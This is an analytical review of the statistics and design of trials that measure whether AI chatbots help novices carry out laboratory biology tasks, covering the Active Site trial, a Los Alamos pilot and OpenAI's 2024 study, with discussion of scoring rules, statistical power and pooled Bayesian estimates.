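Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, to divide among five tasks. This is slightly less than four weeks of full-time work. Active Site calls it a compressed timeframe and lists it among the likely reasons for the low success rates. Someone working full time for a year would have about 2,000 hours, nearly 13 times as many. Calendar time also matters, because biological material takes time to grow. A person working ten hours a week would take almost four months to work 156 hours, and would spend fewer of those hours waiting.

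The dispute over tacit knowledge is partly about whether the extra time would be enough. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 tries to get pipetting right. The results of the trial's warm-up task fit better with the view of Jia and colleagues that basic techniques are quick to learn. Participants who passed micropipetting made a median of eight assessed attempts in the internet arm and five in the AI arm. However, some had used a pipette before, and any amount of unrecorded practice may have preceded an assessed attempt.

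An actor's persistence affects how much a gain in speed is worth. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe a highly dedicated actor who has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure. Suppose that AI raises the chance of success at each attempt from 5% to 10%, and that nothing else changes between attempts.

| Chance of stopping after each failure | Eventual success without AI | Eventual success with AI | Ratio |
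|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 92% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 1.9 |

AI mostly saves time for a dedicated actor, but it nearly doubles the chance that one who soon gives up will ever succeed. Running out of money or getting caught has the same effect as giving up, so even a very determined actor may have only a few attempts. In that case, results after one or two attempts are more relevant than results after eight weeks, and the first-attempt ratio at Los Alamos is not just an artefact of stopping early. For a patient actor with secure funding and little risk of discovery, the relevant measure is the level at which the success curve flattens out, which the Active Site trial was too short to show.

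A study can serve both threat models if it runs for as long as is practical and reports the success rates at several times fixed in advance. If researchers pick the time afterwards, they can choose whichever ratio they prefer.

### Results that age

The Active Site trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results about six months later, on 18 February 2026. According to the METR account, four new frontier models launched during the trial, and companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A trial like this therefore cannot inform the release of the models it tests unless the company waits for the results. Participants in the Los Alamos study, with results from December 2025, used an even older model, o1, the predecessor of the o3 model available to Active Site's participants.

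The internet arm's success rates should remain useful for some time, because what novices can do with videos and textbooks probably changes slowly. The AI arm's rates depend on the models and on how people use them, and both change quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. Putting the participants' old questions to a new model can update the AI arm's results with little effort, but it can't show what participants would have asked next after a better answer, or whether they could have followed that answer at the bench.

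Better models do not necessarily give a real actor more help, because their safeguards may also be stronger. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautionary safety measures in 2025. A trial with the classifiers off would measure the improvement in the models but miss any effect of the stronger safeguards.

No wet-lab trial with 2026 models appears to have published results by November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. The closest thing to an announcement comes from the AI company Reflection, which says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models. In the trial of its own model, Beam, participants had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because the trial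 compared one model with another, even a large difference would not have shown how much either helps beyond internet access alone.

Active Site intends to repeat its trial. If the next trial also has a longer AI course or more laboratory time, a larger effect could come from those changes or from better models. The two trials would be much easier to compare if the next one included a new internet arm and kept the original tasks, hours and course for at least part of the new AI arm.

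## Scoring success and tracing the causes of failure

A repeat trial would also have to keep the original scoring rules, because the results depend on what researchers count as success. Hong and colleagues scored each task on final success and on an easier milestone partway through, such as one round of cell growth instead of three. They also divided the four tasks after the micropipetting warm-up into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got.

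### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

The AI arm had the higher success rate at 21 of those steps, all except final success at molecular cloning. But only four people completed the core sequence with AI, compared with five without it. Results on the milestones, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial, were more mixed than results on the steps.

| Task | Milestone, internet arm (of 76) | Milestone, AI arm (of 77) | Risk ratio | Final success, internet arm | Final success, AI arm | Risk ratio |
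|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 | 58 | 1.17 | 42 | 53 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 22 | 1.21 | 14 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 10 | 10 | 0.99 | 9 | 14 | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 7 | 14 | 1.97 | 5 | 8 | 1.58 |

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. If they were, and AI made no difference, the chance of a lead at 21 or more steps would be about 1 in 180,000, the same as getting at least 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. But people have to pass the early steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an arm that gets ahead at the start tends to stay ahead. The four tasks are also linked, since only people who had passed cell culture could attempt virus production. The 22 steps therefore amount to perhaps three or four separate pieces of evidence.

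Participants can complete eight of the steps without doing any work correctly. In each task, the first step is complete when the participant reports having started. In three of the tasks, the second step is to request materials, whether or not they are the right ones. In cell culture, it is to make an attempt, even if it fails. A chatbot can list materials in seconds, so a lead for the AI group at these steps may show only that people with AI got started more readily.

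The number of steps at which the AI arm led also depends on small choices of definition. One step in virus production uses the same measurement as the milestone, but its threshold is a fifth as high. Ten people in each arm reached the milestone, but the AI arm had one more member, so its success rate was very slightly lower. If the step had used the milestone's threshold, the AI arm would have led at 20 steps instead of 21.

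Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the furthest step each person reached. It estimates one odds ratio per task, assuming that AI multiplies the odds of reaching any given step by the same factor. The probability that AI helped, given the data and the model's assumptions, ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks, which leaves about a one-in-five chance at the low end that AI made no difference or did harm. The assumption of a constant factor also fits cloning poorly. The AI arm's odds of reaching the milestone were 1.29 times the internet arm's, but its odds of final success were only 0.82 times as high. Chance could explain the reversal. If it is real, AI was a benefit early in the task and a disadvantage at the end, which a single odds ratio can't show.

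### Early warning or dead end

Hong and colleagues argue that partial progress matters because people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. A novice who can't work out which approach to take or what materials to ask for never gets to practise at the bench. RNA quantification is probably the best example in the trial. Twice as many people reached the milestone with AI as without it, but the task opened only in session 23, so some of them may have run out of time. Step data could also give earlier warning than completion rates. If one obstacle near the end stops almost everyone, completion stays close to zero while AI improves people's work on the earlier steps, then rises suddenly when a better model removes the obstacle.

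A half-finished virus is harmless, and a group that leads in the early steps may never turn that lead into a finished product. In cloning, participants reached the milestone with one nearly correct plasmid but needed two perfect ones to pass. Of the 22 people in the AI arm who reached the milestone, 12 passed (55%), compared with 14 of 18 in the internet arm (78%). If those 22 had passed at the internet arm's rate, about 17 would have passed, and the risk ratio would have been 1.20 instead of 0.85.

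The difference between 55% and 78% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). If it is not, there are two plausible explanations. AI may have helped some weaker participants reach the milestone when they would otherwise have dropped out earlier, which would lower the finishing rate without preventing anyone from succeeding. Or people who had followed a chatbot's instructions without understanding them may have been worse at finding the last mistakes, in which case AI did prevent some of them from succeeding.

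How well partial progress indicates skill depends on the task and on why people stopped. If they stopped because the trial ended, their progress is a reasonable sign of what they could do with more time, but more time might not have helped people who couldn't see what was wrong. Researchers could check which explanation fits by counting how many of the people who had reached a late step by week 6 finished by week 8. A claim that novices can make something should still rest on completion, and a lead at late steps deserves more weight than a lead at "requested materials".

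### How the pass mark moves the result

The Los Alamos pilot is small enough to show the effect of scoring person by person. Romero-Severson and colleagues published each participant's results, and four different ratios can be calculated for the same ten people.

| What counts as success | Internet arm | AI arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing all the daily checks on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
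| The same, with the product confirmed | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2.0 |
| Passing all the daily checks within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.33 |
| The same, with the product confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

One person in the AI arm passed every check on the first attempt but had no detectable product. The checks relied mainly on whether bacteria had grown overnight, and bacteria can grow without making the product. For the internet arm, the paper's text describes one additional success on the second attempt, but the table lists two, and the total of three given in the text requires two. Two people in the internet arm resumed at day 2 for their second attempt, while everyone else who tried again repeated day 1.

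Requiring a confirmed product lowers the ratio for first attempts and raises it for two attempts, so a stricter standard does not reliably favour either arm. The sample is so small that each change comes from one or two participants. The best protection is to choose the measure in advance. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest basing it on the threat model. For a lone actor with few resources, they would score whether people complete the procedure with limited materials. For an actor who needs a certain quantity, they would measure how much of a harmless substitute people produce.

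In the Active Site trial, researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production fivefold after the last session but before they knew who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour AI. They could still have changed the ratio unintentionally. Suppose, for example, that AI doubles the amount of virus a typical participant makes, and that about two thirds of the people in each arm fall within a factor of 4.5 of their arm's typical amount.

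| Pass mark | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 3.7% | 3.0 |
| One fifth of the original | 12% | 24% | 2.0 |

In both rows, AI has the same effect on the amount of virus produced. The higher pass mark makes the ratio larger but would leave about four successes in the whole trial, too few to learn much from. Lowering the mark was therefore sensible. Hong and colleagues say they did so because of a shortage of DNA, which was a fault in the trial rather than in the participants. Reporting results under both marks, along with the amounts people produced, would show readers how much the results depend on the change. The change also affects the main result, because participants had to pass virus production to complete the core sequence.

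The lower mark may also explain why the milestone table shows 14 people in the AI arm achieving final success at virus production but only ten reaching the milestone, which was supposed to be easier. An earlier amendment raises fewer concerns because no result could have influenced it. Hong and colleagues reduced the amount of DNA required for cloning before anyone had submitted a sample.

### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

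In the cloning task, the AI arm led until the final step, and Rodriguez and colleagues tried to find where its members went wrong. They reconstructed each participant's timeline and read the conversations with the AI models. Before starting at the bench, participants decided on paper which pieces of DNA to combine and by what method. The researchers concentrated on this decision because nobody could succeed without getting it right, a model with enough context should be able to help with it, and the laboratory notebooks recorded what each person had done.

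Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials. The original coding counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and did not necessarily know which to use. Only 12 succeeded, so the coding made it look as though the other 44 had known what to do and failed at the lab work. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, they found that 27 had combined the wrong pieces and another four had used the wrong method.

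| Where the 77 people ended up | Original coding | Notebook coding |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong choice on paper | 4 | 31 |
| Right choice on paper, failed at the bench | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench after the right choice | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

Bench work accounts for 44 of the 65 failures (68%) on the first count, but 17 (26%) on the second, which uses the notebook coding. The cloning result is poor evidence that a lack of tacit skill kept novices from benefiting from AI, because most of those who failed had either made the wrong choice on paper or never got as far as requesting materials. Tacit skill may still have mattered a good deal, since even on the notebook coding, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed to carry it out.

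Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure, since people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The figure is based on only 29 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%. The people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled or more careful than the rest. Suppose 20 of the 60 were careful and had an 80% chance of choosing correctly and a 60% chance of succeeding at the bench with the right plan, while the other 40 had a one-third chance of choosing correctly and a 20% chance of succeeding with the right plan. About 29 people would choose correctly and about 12 of them would succeed, almost exactly as in the trial. If all 60 had been given the right plan, however, only 20 (33%) would have succeeded.

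Coding participants by their last attempt could distort the figures in either direction. A participant might have started with the right plan, made a handling error, blamed the plan, and switched to a worse one. The notebook coding would count this as a planning failure, although the first error was in the lab work. Another participant might have found the right plan only in the final week and had time for one attempt, which would make the lab work look harder than it was.

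The distinction affects what to expect from better models. If the 31 people who chose wrongly on paper had received correct advice and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 people in the AI arm would have finished instead of 12, which is 1.8 times the internet arm's rate. In the example with careful and less careful participants, the ratio would be 1.4. In either case, the AI arm's slight disadvantage would become an advantage, even if no participant's hands-on skill improved.

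SecureBio has a position in the wider argument, having published the article in which Jia and colleagues argue that laboratory inexperience is a weak barrier. The article came out a week before the reanalysis, and Mak is an author of both. This is a reason to want a second group to code the notebooks, but it is little reason to doubt the correction itself, since requesting the right pieces among several others isn't the same as choosing them. To find out whether AI advice caused the mistakes, researchers would also need to code the internet arm's notebooks in the same way. Fourteen people in that arm succeeded, so they must have made the right choice without AI advice.

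### Do 2026 models still make these mistakes?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models on which pieces and method to choose. This is good evidence about the particular decision on which 31 people failed, but weaker evidence about cloning in general, where 2026 models have had less favorable results in other tests.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can write a complete cloning plan that someone could carry out. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of its attempts at developing a protocol. Given ten attempts at each of 50 protocol tasks, it solved 36 at least once. Most failures were near misses containing an error that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch.

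An expert who asks for ten plans might recognise a good one, so the relevant figure for experts is the 72% of tasks that the model solved at least once. A novice probably can't tell the plans apart, so their success rate would be closer to the 27%, and they may lose days at the bench finding out that a plan doesn't work. The benchmark's tasks may well be harder than Active Site's simplified version, which would reconcile its low scores with the improvement that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

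Older benchmarks did little to reveal the problem. According to *LABBench2* (2026), models had already outscored people on the cloning questions in the original LAB-Bench, although the human scores come with caveats. Hong and colleagues selected the models for their trial by their performance on cloning questions, but those models still gave participants wrong advice. *LABBench2* includes tasks that require a complete protocol, which is closer to what the novices needed.

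### Separating the model's errors from the user's

A failed sample alone doesn't show whether the model gave bad advice, the user misunderstood good advice, or the user's hand slipped. Comparing the chat transcript with the user's lab notebook narrows down the cause.

| Advice in the transcript | Choice in the notebook | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The same wrong choice | The model's error |
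| Right | A different, wrong choice | The user misunderstood or distrusted the advice |
| Right | The right choice | A slip at the bench, or faulty materials |
| None on this point | A wrong choice | The user's own error, including the failure to ask |

A model may give wrong advice because the participant left out a crucial fact, even though its answer fits the question asked. To check for this, researchers can add the missing fact and ask the same model again several times, because answers vary. If the answers are then correct, a better question would have solved the problem, and if they are still wrong, the model was not capable of answering it.

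A simpler check for written tests is to run the model without a user. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some of the novices' mistakes arose in the interaction between user and model. A wet-lab trial has no such ready-made comparison, because participants write their own questions for the model.

Models also have to interpret results, and a participant may discard a good sample because the model misread a photograph of it. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) describes an OpenAI benchmark, BioBasicsBench, with 100 tasks that use images and instrument readings from real experiments. Scores on a test like this could indicate how often misreading is likely to cause failures. Researchers could check this more directly by asking specialists to interpret the images that participants uploaded and comparing the specialists' answers with the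 model's.

Slips of the hand are the hardest mistakes to trace because participants write in their notebooks what they believe they did, so someone has to watch them work. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend having several observers who take notes independently, count the number and type of mistakes in each part of the procedure, and avoid guessing what participants are thinking. In a trial the size of Active Site's, watching everyone throughout would take almost 24,000 hours (153 people for 156 hours each), so researchers would have to film the work or observe only the most difficult parts. Observers also need firm rules on when to step in, and they need to record each time they do. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the participant or the observer got past the obstacle.

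All these records cover only the people who reached a given stage, so they can't show how the others would have done there. To find out, researchers need to have every participant attempt every stage, even after failing an earlier one. In cloning, they could score each participant's own plan and then give everyone a correct one for the bench work. Participants who fail with the correct plan lacked the skill to carry it out, however good their advice was. Researchers could also have a trained technician carry out the participants' original plans. If the technician succeeds with a plan that failed when the participant tried it, the plan was sound and the problem was in the participant's bench work.

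Giving participants the correct plan has drawbacks, because they might have found it themselves, and what they learn from it could help them with other tasks. Hong and colleagues also let participants choose which task to work on, so some may have given up on cloning to spend more time on something else. Researchers could address much of this by setting a date late in the trial and giving the plan to a random half of the participants still stuck at the planning stage. They could then measure how well those given the plan do at the bench and how many of the others correct their own mistakes.

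## Working out the sample size and reading the statistics

Even a trial that scores success fairly can miss a real benefit if too few people take part. Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size finds a significant effect when an effect of a stated size exists. A study with 80% power misses such an effect one time in five. Power depends on the size of the effect, so the same trial can be likely to detect a tripling of the success rate but unlikely to detect an increase of a quarter.

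### How many people a trial needs

To compare two success rates, researchers can estimate the number of people they need with a standard formula:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of people in each arm |
| p₁ | Success rate expected in the internet arm |
| p₂ | Success rate in the AI arm if AI has the effect that researchers want to be able to detect |
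| z_α | How many standard errors above zero the difference must be to count as significant (1.645 for a one-sided 5% test) |
| z_β | Extra margin that gives the desired power (0.842 for 80%, 1.282 for 90%) |

The terms p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) measure how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A one-sided test can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test can also detect harm, but its z_α of 1.96 requires more people.

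For the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence, and they wanted 90% power on a one-sided 5% test. The first term is (1.645 + 1.282)², or 8.57, the variances of the two arms sum to 0.393, and the squared difference is 0.216², or 0.0467. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives about 72 people per arm. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 75, the number in their plan.

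The 18.8% came from the planned success rates for the three core tasks. If success at cell culture were unrelated to success at virus production, 22% of the internet arm would pass both. Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40, which raises this to 32%, and 58.5% of those people would also pass cloning. For the AI arm, they planned on success rates of 58% at cell culture, 85.5% at cloning and 63% at virus production. They therefore expected AI to add 27 percentage points at cloning and only 5 at cell culture, but in the trial the larger gain came at cell culture.

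### What the trial could have detected

Only 6.6% of the internet arm completed the core sequence. At that rate and with about 76 people per arm, the AI arm would have needed a success rate of about 20%, three times the internet arm's, for the trial to have 80% power. Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used for the main result, is somewhat stricter than the formula behind that estimate and raises the required rate to about 21%.

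Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. The formula gives slightly lower figures, 34% and 67%. A full calculation with Fisher's exact test gives about 23% and 58%. By any of these estimates, the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

The trial had a better chance of detecting the effect it was designed for, a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. Hong and colleagues fairly describe the trial as underpowered, but if AI had multiplied the odds by that much at the lower success rate, the trial would still have been more likely than not to detect it.

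A new trial would need about 320 people per arm, or about 350 with Fisher's exact test, to have 80% power to detect a doubling of the odds, assuming the same 6.6% success rate in the internet arm. But that rate comes from five successes among 76 people, and its 95% confidence interval is 2.8% to 14.5%. The required sample size varies a good deal over that range.

| Success rate in the internet arm | Success rate in the AI arm if the odds doubled | People needed per arm |
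|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (bottom of the interval for the core sequence) | 5.4% | 690 |
| 6.6% (observed for the core sequence) | 12.3% | 320 |
| 14.5% (top of the interval) | 25.3% | 165 |
| 55.3% (observed for cell culture) | 71.2% | 110 |

A team that plans on a rate of 6.6% could still end up with only half the people it needs. It could guard against this by planning for a lower rate, or by checking the combined success rate of both arms partway through and recruiting more people if that rate is low. This check doesn't show which arm is ahead, so it does little to bias the result. But recruiting late is awkward when everyone has to work in the same laboratory during the same eight weeks.

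Cost also limits the sample size. At Active Site's cost of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million, though some costs, such as task design, would not rise with the number of participants.

### Reading the interval for the main result

The risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This is fairly strong evidence against a tripling of these novices' success rate, but it does not rule out a doubling or a halving.

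The planned risk ratio was 40.4/18.8, or 2.15, which lies inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect that its designers had expected. But it clearly excluded the planned absolute gain of 21.6 percentage points, because the AI arm's success rate was 1.4 points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. Both are true because a small absolute gain can be a large relative one when few people succeed. For example, true success rates of 4% and 10% would fit the data reasonably well, and they differ by only six points but have a ratio of 2.5.

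The ratio measures how much AI changes a novice's chances of success. The AI arm's own success rate, 5.2% (interval 2.0% to 12.6%), is a better guide to how many novices might succeed, and a low rate can be reassuring even if nobody knows how much of it is due to AI.

The intervals for the separate tasks tell more than their p-values do.

| Task | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Excludes a doubling? |
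|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | Yes |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | Yes |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | Yes |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | No |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | No |

More than half the internet arm succeeded at the first two tasks, so AI could not have doubled the success rate on those. The cloning result is more informative. Its p-value of 0.75 shows only that AI had no detectable benefit, but the interval makes it unlikely that the 2025 models doubled novices' success rate.

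A study meant to show that a model is safe must do more than fail to find a significant benefit, because a company could get that result by testing very few people. The study should aim to rule out an effect large enough to cause concern, and the researchers should specify that effect in advance. Equivalence tests work this way, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering them when researchers expect a small effect or none. If AI makes no difference and 6.6% of people succeed in each arm, a trial would need about 460 people per arm, six times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes a doubling of the success rate.

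### OpenAI's 2024 study and the problem of many tests

With a 5% threshold, one test in twenty gives a significant result by chance when there is no effect. A study that runs many tests is therefore likely to get at least one false positive. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but each test then needs much stronger evidence.

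The correction caused a dispute over OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early study of written answers. The study tested 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone answered five questions about different stages of making a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. The experts assigned to GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the other group used the standard version, so the two groups' gains are not directly comparable.

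Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI made 50 comparisons, testing five measures on each of five tasks in both groups. None of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only that.

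With 50 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 92%, so some correction for multiple tests was reasonable. But if OpenAI applied the correction to all 50 tests together, each needed a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people in each arm of each group, a single one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.001, the same power requires a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of human performance.

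Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He thought it suited a search through many unrelated possibilities with no prior hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He also pointed out that a non-significant result can't prove there is no effect, especially with 25 people per arm. Walsh calls the correction the critics' core objection and writes that the results would have been significant without it, though OpenAI claims this only for total accuracy in its footnote.

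Marcus is right that a single measure of total accuracy would have answered the main question without a correction, as long as OpenAI had chosen that measure before seeing the data. Some of his other arguments are weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 reached a high score more often on each of the five tasks, and compares this to five coin tosses landing the same way, which has a chance of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the stronger experts happened to be in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to be ahead on every task. He also highlights a fourfold advantage on one task, where four of 25 experts reached the high score with GPT-4 and one of 25 did without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17 for that difference, and he picked the task after seeing the results. He proposes a follow-up with a larger group of experts and one test registered in advance, which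 would avoid both problems.

The usual statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, but OpenAI argued that false negatives may be much worse in a study meant to give early warning of danger. Researchers can reduce false negatives by choosing a less strict significance threshold before the study. For a trial of Active Site's size with a 6.6% success rate in the internet arm, raising the one-sided threshold from 5% to 20% would increase the power to detect doubled odds from about 34% to 65%, according to the formula. However, up to one in five studies of harmless models would then produce a false alarm. That could be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a larger study, but probably not if it blocks a release.

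### How much depends on the choice of test

The Active Site trial had a single primary outcome, so the main result needed no correction for multiple comparisons. Hong and colleagues also didn't adjust the tests for the four secondary tasks, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill and that adjusting would be overly conservative. That argument is reasonable for someone interested only in cell culture, but anyone looking through all four results for a significant one faces a 19% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent.

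The result for cell culture depends on which test and which participants are included.

| Analysis of cell culture | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test, all 153 participants | 0.059 |
| Two-proportion z-test, all 153 participants | 0.042 |
| Fisher's exact test, the 128 who attended nearly every session | 0.025 |
| Threshold after a Bonferroni correction for four tasks | 0.0125 |

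The z-test compares the difference with its approximate standard error. The figure of 0.042 is a recalculation without the small-sample adjustment that some software applies. Hong and colleagues originally registered this test, but switched to Fisher's exact test in their analysis plan because so few people were succeeding at some tasks. They made the switch before they knew which results belonged to which arm. The change was clearly right for the core sequence, but 95 people passed cell culture, so the z-test would have been adequate there and the result would have counted as significant.

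The third row excludes 25 people, 12 from the internet arm and 13 from the AI arm. Two of the excluded people in each arm had passed cell culture. Excluding people for poor attendance can bias the comparison if AI affects who keeps coming. Almost equal numbers in each arm dropped out or missed sessions, but the people who did so could still differ between arms, so the analysis that includes everyone is safer.

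These p-values all provide similar evidence that AI probably helped somewhat with cell culture, and none is very convincing alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating p-values as a scale of evidence rather than as pass or fail, and always reporting them with an effect size and interval. It also recommends a p-value below 0.005 for any new claim about what AI causes. No result for task success in the Active Site trial comes close to that threshold.

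### Pooling the tasks in one model

With so few successes at the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also looked for a way to use all the data at once. After seeing the results, they fitted a Bayesian model, which starts with a rough assumption about which effects are plausible (the prior) and updates it with the data. In simplified form, the model is:

log-odds of success = difficulty of the task + skill of the participant + effect of AI on that task

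AI can have a different effect on each task, but the model assumes that these effects vary around a common average. It estimates the average and the amount of variation from the data. With this method, called partial pooling, the fewer successes a task has, the more its estimate moves towards the average.

For the core sequence, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. If the model and its prior are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies inside the credible interval. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. The top of this credible interval is 3.4 times the bottom, compared with 11 times for the unpooled result.

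Pooling gained this precision by using evidence from other tasks. Only nine people completed the core sequence, but 95 passed cell culture and more than 120 passed micropipetting. The model also compares each person's results across tasks, so it can account for differences in ability. When Hong and colleagues tested versions of the model on results not used to fit them, the versions that included individual skill predicted far better than those without it.

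The assumption that AI has similar effects on the different tasks has much weaker support. Among the versions that included individual skill, the one that pooled the tasks scored −309.0 on this check, and the one that treated them separately scored −310.8. Higher is better, but each score had a standard error of about 16. The difference between the scores is less uncertain than the scores themselves because the two versions are closely related, but it is still small. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether AI's effect on cell culture predicts its effect on cloning. Yet this assumption is the main reason the estimate for the core sequence rises from 0.79 to 1.32.

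The model also predicts a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" untested task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of a benefit. This assumes the task comes from the same population as the five tasks in the trial. That might be reasonable for another routine bench technique taught in the same courses, but it is a much bigger assumption for a task such as obtaining materials or diagnosing an undocumented failure. The estimate of how much AI's effect varies from task to task is based on only five tasks, so it may depend noticeably on the prior.

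Hong and colleagues conclude that the model likely rules out effects above 2.62-fold on a typical task. The top of the confidence interval for the core sequence happens to be the same number, but that limit applies to people like those in the trial completing three particular tasks. The model's limit applies to a single unspecified task, and only if that task resembles the five. Neither is a limit on how much AI could help someone who has to complete many tasks in a row.

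Even so, the pooled estimate is probably a better guess at AI's average effect in this trial than the result from any single task, and it puts most of the probability on a modest benefit. A future trial could make such an estimate more convincing by registering the model beforehand and naming the tasks the prediction should apply to.

### What ten people can show

Small studies need methods that remain accurate when only a few people succeed, such as Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes. On the first attempt in the Los Alamos pilot, described by Romero-Severson and colleagues, three of the five people with AI finished, as did one of the five without it. Suppose that AI made no difference, so that the same four people would have finished in either arm. There are 210 ways to choose four people from the ten participants. In 50 of them, exactly three are in the AI arm, and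 in another five, all four are. The one-sided p-value is therefore 55/210, or 0.26.

After the second attempt, when the counts were four and three, the p-value was 0.50. With five people in each arm, the smallest differences that would be significant at the 5% level are four against none and five against one. The approximate 95% interval for the first-attempt ratio of 3 runs from 0.45 to 20, so the pilot is compatible with AI hindering people considerably or helping them enormously.

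If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, the formula would give a sample of only 16 people per arm for 80% power, or about 22 with Fisher's exact test. But a rate measured in five people is a poor basis for planning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of the "winner's curse", the tendency of small studies to exaggerate the effects they detect. A small study can reach significance only if the observed difference is large, so when the true effect is moderate, a significant result usually means that chance has inflated the estimate. The Active Site trial would have had the same problem, because only a ratio of about 2.6 or more would have been significant. If AI had doubled the odds, the true ratio would have been about 1.9, so a significant result would have overstated it.

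Hong and colleagues list the Los Alamos pilot with work described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) and by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). They say such hands-on studies have at most ten participants, cover a short period, or both. By the reasoning above, a study with ten participants could have detected only a very large effect.

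Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write feasible plans for recovering a virus with AI as with the internet alone, and that AISI tested this in a real wet lab. The result comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research covering more than 30 AI systems. It doesn't show that the people who wrote the plans could carry them out, so it doesn't contradict the Active Site result.

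A fivefold difference is stronger evidence when it comes from a larger sample. If five of five people succeeded with AI and one of five without it, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates would run from 0.9 to 29. If 50 of 100 succeeded with AI and 10 of 100 without it, the interval would be 2.7 to 9.3. It also matters whether "times as likely" refers to success rates or to odds. If 20% succeeded without AI, multiplying the odds by five would raise the success rate to 56%, which is only 2.8 times as high.

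Transformer also quotes AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This finding is about success rather than uplift. Five people in the Active Site trial completed the core sequence without AI, so successes among people with AI do not show that AI was the reason they succeeded. However, even a few successes can be enough to show that some novices can do such work.

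### Description or hypothesis testing?

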